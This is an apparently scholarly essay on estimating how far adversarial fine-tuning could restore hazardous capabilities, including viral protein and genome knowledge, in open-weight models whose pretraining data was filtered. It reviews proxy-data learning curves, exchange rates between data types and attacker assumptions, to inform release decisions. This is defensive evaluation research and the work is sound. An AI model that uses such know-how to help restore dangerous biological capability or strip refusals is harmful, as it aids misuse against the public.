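If viral sequences are of average length, the unfiltered models were pretrained on about 2.8 billion tokens of them. Each fine-tuning token therefore had the same effect as roughly 7 to 11 tokens of viral pretraining data for the 150-million-parameter model, and 2 to 4 for the largest. These ratios count tokens processed, including repeats, so they do not show how many distinct sequences an attacker would need. They are also rough because the filter removed close non-viral relatives of the viral proteins, and the fine-tuning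 data did not include those relatives.

The loss on viral proteins depended more on which sequences the filter removed than on how many. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of all sequences) raised this loss by 0.102 nats, while removing 42 times as many sequences raised it by 0.161 nats. The share of documents a developer filters out is therefore a poor guide to how much capability the model loses, or how much data an attacker would need to restore it.

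Maiwald and colleagues also tested transfer by fine-tuning a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins and measuring how well it predicted the effects of mutations in viral ones. Its average rank correlation with the laboratory results rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. Adding viral measurements to the training data raised the share closed to 82%. On viral tests unrelated to the training data, the shares were only 33% and 51%.

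The 63% overstates how much the non-viral data made up for the missing viral data, because the same training also improved the unfiltered model. Both models may have learned what kind of answer the task required. The filtered model was about 0.116 behind the unfiltered model before this training and 0.091 behind after both models had received it, so the non-viral data closed only about a fifth of the gap.

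### Target and proxy data for a genome model

Two groups ran similar tests on Evo 2, an open model of DNA sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells) from the training data. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so neither group could calculate how much fine-tuning data would fully replace the excluded data.

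In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues compared target data with proxy data directly. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and another on 181 genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. The table gives the median perplexity of each version (lower is better).

| Version | On the 110 human-virus genomes | On 12 held-out human-virus genomes |
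|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| After proxy data | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| After target data | 2.16 | 3.55 |

Target data lowered the loss on the held-out genomes by about 0.076 nats, and proxy data lowered it by about 0.027 nats. The attacker's gain was nearly three times the transferred gain, but with only 12 genomes the difference was not statistically significant. Target data lowered the loss on the training genomes by 0.575 nats, so the model mostly learned those particular genomes. An evaluator who tested on the training data would have overestimated the gain on new viruses by a factor of more than seven.

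Even the small proxy gain may not reflect any knowledge about viruses. Black and colleagues shortened the sequences that the model could process at once, and they suspect that this damaged the original model and that fine-tuning partly repaired it. An evaluator should subtract any gain from such a repair, for the same reason as a gain from the model no longer refusing. The researchers tried only one amount of each kind of data, so they had no learning curves from which to calculate an exchange rate.

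They also tested whether the model could predict the effects of mutations in a virus absent from its training data. The version trained on target data scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The original model and the one trained on proxy data did no better than guessing, while a specialised tool scored 0.8.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how far learning spreads between related viruses. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on most species in a genus and tested it on one they had left out. Within 50 steps, the model's perplexity on that species fell to the level of harmless sequences from its pretraining data. When they left out a whole genus instead, perplexity fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps in one family of viruses, and did not fall significantly in another even after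 2,000. A proxy can therefore work well for a close relative but be nearly useless for a slightly more distant one. Wei and colleagues measured several training lengths but did not fit a curve or convert the results into an equivalent amount of data.

They also measured how well the model ranked the effects of mutations. Fine-tuning on viral genomes raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. However, a linear readout of the original model's internal activity, without any fine-tuning, reached 0.159 on most of the same data. They conclude that the model already contained much of the relevant information.

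That conclusion is only partly justified, because they trained the readout on 5,600 labelled mutations. The same method scored about 0.10 with a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences, judging by the 53% advantage they report for Evo 2. So roughly two thirds of the readout's score required no genome model. A low score before fine-tuning can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the test fails to draw it out. A gain from fine-tuning measures learning only in the first case.

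### Which developers have reported such tests

Casper and colleagues knew of such tests only for gpt-oss, but at least one other developer has since reported some. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes adversarial fine-tuning of variants of the company's open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small.

Thinking Machines also brought in outside testers, including the research organisation FAR.AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks. Overall, they found no capabilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models, and in tests of safeguards they found no meaningful weakness compared with those models.

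OpenAI likewise based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on a comparison with models already available. This is easier than estimating the attacker's gain, because an evaluator only has to rank models on the same tests. But each release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could bring open models to dangerous levels without any single release standing out, and they recommend assessing the absolute risk as well.

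## The argument from proxy curve to attacker's gain, premise by premise

Assessing absolute risk means estimating the attacker's gain, and an evaluator who does this from a proxy learning curve relies on five premises:

1. The evaluator measured the curve with as much skill and effort as the attacker would use.
2. The evaluator knows how many proxy examples one target example is worth, or can at least put bounds on the number.
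3. The curve keeps its form up to the amount of data the attacker can use.
4. The test score tracks the dangerous capability.
5. The evaluator knows how much data the attacker has and how good they are.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on up to 100,000 harmless examples, and the error rate on a test follows

error = 0.50 · n^−0.15

where n is the number of proxy examples in thousands. After the largest run, the model scores 75%. The evaluator thinks an attacker could collect 20,000 real examples, each worth somewhere between 3 and 300 proxy examples. The developer will not release the model if an attacker could raise the score above 80%. All of these numbers are invented.

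| Proxy examples per real example | Equivalent proxy examples | Predicted score | Distance beyond the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60,000 | 73% | none |
| 22.5 | 450,000 | 80% | 4.5 times |
| 30 | 600,000 | 81% | 6 times |
| 300 | 6 million | 86% | 60 times |

The attacker's score could be from 73% to 86%, so the evaluator can't tell whether it would pass 80%. The score would pass 80% if a real example is worth more than about 22 proxy examples. The top of the range also relies on extrapolating the curve to 60 times the largest amount of data measured.

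### The attacker's skill and effort

A more skilful attacker would get more out of the same data. If the attacker's recipe made every example count as two, the error rate would fall by 10% and the range would become 76% to 88%. Real recipes can differ by more than that. Kotha and Liang made some target data almost ten times as useful by changing the training schedule.

Developers' own tests also tend to be weaker than other people's attacks. Papers on defences added after pretraining often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result they know of from a separate team's tests is resistance to only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Those tests measured how long a safeguard lasted rather than how much a model learned, but a weak attack would distort a learning curve in the same way.

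A developer may underestimate what attackers could do with its model even if it has better tools and more money than almost any of them. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's internal training methods, but they list their simple tool set-ups among the reasons they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. The developer's advantages also offer less reassurance for open weights, because people can keep working on a released model for years, using methods that did not exist when the developer tested it.

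Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or inconsistent. Zhang wants them to write these assumptions down before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan. Developers would describe the attacker's technical skill, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Wallace and colleagues specified most of these, but not how many people the attacker has or how long those people can work.

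If this premise fails, the estimate is usually too low. It can be too high if the evaluator used methods that no realistic attacker could match.

### Why proxy runs cannot reveal the exchange rate

An evaluator might hope to work out the exchange rate by training on plenty of proxy data and testing on the hazardous domain. This cannot work, even with a perfect hazardous test. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, uses a law in which text from one domain counts as a fraction of text from another. For one target domain and one proxy, it becomes

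L = E + c · (w · n_t + (1 − w) · n_p)^−a

L is the loss on target text, n_t and n_p are the amounts of target and proxy data, and E, c, a and w are constants to fit. One unit of target data is worth w / (1 − w) units of proxy data. If no run includes target data, n_t is zero and the law reduces to

L = E + [c · (1 − w)^−a] · n_p^−a

The runs then determine the value of the bracket but not w. With a = 0.2, the bracket is 1.15 if w is 0.5 and c is 1, and it is also 1.15 if w is 0.99 and c is 0.46. Both versions fit every proxy run equally well, but a target example is worth 1 proxy example in the first and 99 in the second.

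The same problem affects the transfer-gap law, because Barnett needed text from each dataset to fit that dataset's constants. An evaluator who has no hazardous training data must use a rate from other pairs of domains or put bounds on it. A little hazardous data would let the evaluator calibrate the estimate against a few real measurements.

If the assumed rate is too low or too high, so is the estimate of the attacker's gain.

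### Borrowing a rate

Borrowing a rate from a harmless domain assumes that the hazardous domain relates to its proxy in the same way that the harmless domain relates to its own proxy. The measured rates give little support for this assumption, since they ranged from about 2 to 25 among medical scans alone.

In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a whole learning curve in a new domain. They fitted a law to models trained from scratch on general web text, then used it to predict the curve for hospital discharge summaries. They treated the summaries as web text with less variety and used a file-compression program to estimate how much less. The predicted exponent on data was 0.321, close to the 0.325 they found when they trained on the summaries. The predicted loss floor was 4.00 nats, below the fitted value of 4.41. An evaluator who underestimated the floor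 in this way would overestimate the attacker.

The match between the exponents is puzzling. In the formula as printed, a change of domain multiplies the data term and raises the floor but does not change the exponent, so the method should predict the same exponent as for web text. But in a second test, on hospital measurements with added noise, the predicted exponents fall from 0.30 to 0.18 as the noise increases. The printed formula cannot produce this drop, so the predictions must depend on some step that the paper leaves out.

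A bigger obstacle for hazardous domains is that, as Han and colleagues warn, their estimate may fail when the target contains information the source lacks. Hazardous documents are worth collecting because they contain such information. The method also needs a sample of target text to compress, though not to train on.

### Putting bounds on the rate

A lower bound on the rate is fairly easy to defend, because an accurate target example should be worth at least one proxy example on a target test. For an upper bound, the evaluator could take the highest rate found in any harmless pair and add a margin. But if the proxy lacks an essential fact, the rate becomes infinite beyond some point, and no survey of harmless pairs can rule that out.

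It may be better to bound the score instead of the rate. The evaluator could put the relevant hazardous passages in the model's prompt and record how many questions it answers correctly. For questions about facts, training on a passage probably helps no more than having it in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well when the answer was in the prompt, so this bound may often be too high to be useful. It also applies only if the model lacks nothing but facts, so it would not limit what an attacker could gain by training a skill through practice.

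### Anchoring with a few target measurements

*D-CPT Law* shows how much a little training on the target domain can help. The researchers trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. They fitted an extended law to four of the domains, predicted the loss in the other two, and repeated this for all 15 ways of choosing those two.

The extended law describes a new domain by one number, calculated from the model's initial loss and how quickly that loss falls at the start of training. Measuring it takes about 1% of the usual training compute. On the unseen domains, the predictions explained 86% of the variation in loss, compared with 99% when the fit included all six domains.

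With the starting loss alone, the figure for unseen domains was only 59%. An evaluator can get the starting loss from a hazardous test set, but measuring how quickly the loss falls requires some hazardous training data. Adding a third measurement, of how that rate changes, made the predictions worse, at 68%, probably because it is hard to measure accurately. The law also gives every domain the same exponents and only shifts the curve up or down, so it would not capture a steeper fall in loss in a hazardous domain.

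*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) reports that translating a known scaling law to a new dataset can improve predictions substantially with as few as eight models trained on the new data. But these are pretraining runs, and a few hundred hazardous documents would not be enough for even one. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that people deciding whether to collect more data fine-tune on 1% and 10% of what they already have, which takes less compute.

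In the invented example, suppose the evaluator can safely obtain 500 real examples, and training on them raises the score to 65%. The proxy curve reaches 65% at 10,000 examples, so each real example is worth about 20 proxy ones. If the test has 400 questions, the 95% interval for the score is about 5 points on either side. That gives a range of 9 to 52 proxy examples per real one, which is much narrower than 3 to 300. The predicted score after 20,000 real examples is now between 77% and 82%, which still includes the 80% limit.

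That calculation leaves out any error in the proxy curve and assumes the rate stays constant from 500 to 20,000 real examples. If the proxy runs out of useful facts within that range, the rate will rise and the estimate will be too low. A second measurement, with 2,000 real examples, would help show whether the rate is rising.

### The form of the curve

A small error in the exponent would have a limited effect because, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes, the effect grows only with the logarithm of the distance beyond the measured runs. In the example, changing the exponent from 0.15 to 0.13 or 0.17 after the last measurement moves the top of the range by about one point.

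A change in the curve's form would matter much more. If the curve went flat after 100,000 examples, the model would never score above 75%, and the estimate would be too high. If the exponent doubled to 0.30 at that point, the top of the range would be 93%, and the estimate would be too low. A good fit does not rule out either change. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) shows that the exponent that fits a measured curve best can be quite different from the one that extrapolates best.

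A larger run is again the best answer. Training on 450,000 proxy examples would show, without extrapolation, whether the model reaches 80%. But the exchange rate would still be unknown, and a model trained on real data might follow a curve of a different shape, which no amount of proxy training would reveal.

### What the test has to track

The 80% limit in the example is useful only if a model that scores 80% is dangerous and a model that scores less is not. Test scores can overstate the danger if written knowledge does not carry over to practical work, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests it may not. Scores can understate the danger if the attacker can try a thousand times and needs only one success, or can combine the model with tools the test did not allow.

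A low score on a test of a necessary step can support an inability claim even if a high score would mean little. Wallace and colleagues point out that doing badly on their simulated networks is strong evidence that a model lacks necessary skills for cyberattacks, although doing well would not prove that it is highly capable at them. The evaluator then has to show that the step is necessary and that an attacker could not get around it by hiring someone or using another tool.

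*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to use past trials with human participants to train a statistical model that predicts from a new AI model's benchmark scores how much that model would help people do harm. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passes a set threshold. This would be much faster than running a full trial for every release.

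The prediction would be less reliable for a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset. The past trials would mostly involve ordinary models, whose scores reflect broad ability. Narrow training could raise a score without making the model correspondingly more useful, so the prediction could be too high. At least some of the trials would therefore have to include fine-tuned models.

### How much data an attacker has, and how much is needed

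In the example, the figure of 20,000 examples for the attacker's data is as much of a guess as the exchange rate. The calculation uses only the product of the two, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect. If the attacker might have anything from 2,000 to 200,000 examples, the predicted range widens from 73–86% to 62–90%. The estimate errs in the same direction as the evaluator's assumption about how much data the attacker has.

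The attacker's gain also depends on the quality of the data. In *Fool's Gold* (2026), training on plausible but false material restored no hazardous ability and made even an undefended model less accurate. An attacker who cannot tell good sources from bad may therefore gain less than the size of the dataset suggests.

Writers on open-weight risk differed in 2026 on how much of an obstacle this is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that people can fine-tune an open-weight model on new data with minimal cost and effort. Casper and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap, estimating that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. But they consider it unclear whether getting the data is a real bottleneck, and their open questions include how much data a model needs to learn a dangerous capability and how good that data must be.

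Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of attack as one. Removing refusals takes very little data, and Tse and colleagues note that the model itself can generate the examples. Data that adds knowledge the model never had must come from elsewhere, because the model can't write accurate documents about what it doesn't know. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has.

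Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of actor: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with proprietary data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. They think the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest open models concentrates the risk among the well-resourced. However, one capable group can publish its modified model for anyone to download. Even an evaluator who worries mainly about novices should therefore ask how much data the best-supplied group willing to share its model could collect.

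The evaluator doesn't need to know exactly how much data the attacker has. In the example, doubling that data lowers the error rate by only 10%, so an estimate within a factor of two is good enough unless the prediction is close to the limit.

### Ranking models

The premises best support using proxy data to rank models by how dangerous fine-tuning could make them, which an evaluator can often do without knowing the exchange rate. If one model scores higher than another at every amount of proxy data, and the rate is about the same for both, that model will also score higher with the attacker's data.

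A ranking of models based on proxy tests can still be wrong if the developers filtered their pretraining data differently. A model that never saw hazardous text might match another model after proxy training but gain much more from real data. Differences in size can also make the ranking wrong, because a larger model may learn more from each example.

### Staying below a limit on pessimistic assumptions

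An evaluator can support an inability claim without knowing the true exchange rate, as long as the rate they use is surely not too small. The invented model does not support such a claim because it could reach 86%. Suppose another model's error rate is 0.80 · n^−0.05, with n in thousands of proxy examples, so that it scores 36% after 100,000 proxy examples. At 300 proxy examples per real one, the attacker would reach 48%. Even if the attacker had ten times as much data and each example were worth ten times as much, the score would be 59%, well below 80%.

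A serious weakness of this argument is that the curve can be nearly flat because the proxy lacks the facts that matter. Any finite exchange rate between real and proxy data then looks harmless, even though real data might raise the score quickly, so a worse proxy makes the model appear safer. Before relying on such a result, the evaluator should check that a model known to have the relevant knowledge scores well on the test, and that training on a few real examples does not change the score much more than the proxy data did.

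Evidence of danger is easier to get. If a model exceeds the limit after training on harmless data alone, the evaluator needs only a test that tracks the capability, without an exchange rate or extrapolation. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That is nearly right for proxy curves, although a pessimistic conversion can support a claim of safety when there is independent evidence that the proxy teaches the relevant skill.

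### Choosing a safety margin

Tse and colleagues argue that danger thresholds should be set at a lower capability level for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers lose most of their other controls at release. They also want developers to report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk. They leave the size of the margin to an overall judgement about the model, the likely attackers and how well society could cope.

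A proxy curve can help estimate the margin. Suppose the developer wants to keep the attacker's score below 80% even if each real example is worth 300 proxy examples. If a model's error rate falls with the same exponent as in the example, the model must score no more than 63% after 100,000 proxy examples, which gives a margin of 17 points. If the exponent could double after the last measurement, the model would have to score below 32%, which is close to guessing on a test with four options per question. The premises therefore support a margin only for a given exchange rate and form of the curve, and a developer who publishes a margin should also publish these two assumptions.

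When the predicted range includes the limit, the developer has options between full release and none. For models with tolerable but significant risk, Tse and colleagues recommend staged release or access for approved users. Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, let selected security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, then broadened access, and published the weights last. Delaying release can give an evaluator time to measure more of the curve, but it does not remove the risk once the weights are public.

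In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) prioritize testing open-weight models for worst-case misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining them to be harmful. They also want societies to prepare for misuse, since nobody can rely on prevention alone once the weights are released.

### Giving a single number

The premises do not support a point estimate. In the example, an evaluator might take the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, 30 proxy examples per real one, and report that the attacker would score 81%, narrowly passing the limit. But the 30 comes only from the evaluator's guesses about the two ends of the range. If the upper guess had been 100 instead of 300, the middle would have been 17 and the predicted score 79%.

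### A validation that needs no hazardous data

Evaluators could find out how good their estimates are by practising on harmless domains. The test would go as follows:

1. Choose a set of harmless domains, and treat each in turn as if it were forbidden.
2. Predict how much a model would gain from fine-tuning on stated amounts of the forbidden data, using only neighbouring domains and exchange rates from other pairs. Give a 90% interval for each prediction.
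3. Record the predictions, then fine-tune on the forbidden data with the recipe an attacker would use.
4. Count how often the results fell inside the intervals, and how often the gain was larger than predicted.

If an evaluator would have a few real examples in practice, the test should allow the same number. The model's pretraining data should also contain little about the forbidden domains, because developers often filter hazardous text out of pretraining. This rules out ordinary code and mathematics. Suitable domains would include medicine, if the test uses the medicine-free models that Rathi and Radford trained, and fictional material like Barnett's encyclopedia.

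*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains how to turn past errors into intervals. Refitting a curve to resampled runs gives intervals that are too narrow, because they reflect uncertainty about the curve but not the scatter of new results around it. It is better to predict results for cases where they are already known and use the spread of the errors. Those cases have to lie in the direction of the extrapolation, so an evaluator predicting results in a new domain needs to hold out whole domains, not just the largest runs in a familiar one. With 20 held-out domains, the largest overestimate and the largest underestimate set the 90% interval.

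Establishing a good record would take many domains. If all 20 results in a fresh test fell inside their intervals, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above 86%. Showing that it is above 95% would take 59 domains without a miss, or more if some overlap. The record would also apply to a hazardous domain only if that domain behaves like the harmless ones. It might not, for example if practitioners rarely write down the crucial steps.

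Several studies have carried out parts of this test. The D-CPT experiments predicted results in unseen domains, but they used some target training, measured only loss and did not check how often prediction intervals contained the actual result. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) checked this within single domains, with no change from proxy to target. It extended learning curves to between 2 and 50 times the original data, and its 95% intervals contained the result 100% of the time, so they were somewhat too wide.

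*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has the most demanding design. It tested forecasts on the five most capable of 17 models and on fine-tuning datasets, all of them new to the forecaster. But it predicted whether fine-tuning would make a model misbehave, not how much capability the model would gain. No published study appears to have predicted capability gains in withheld domains and then counted how often the actual gains fell within the predicted intervals.
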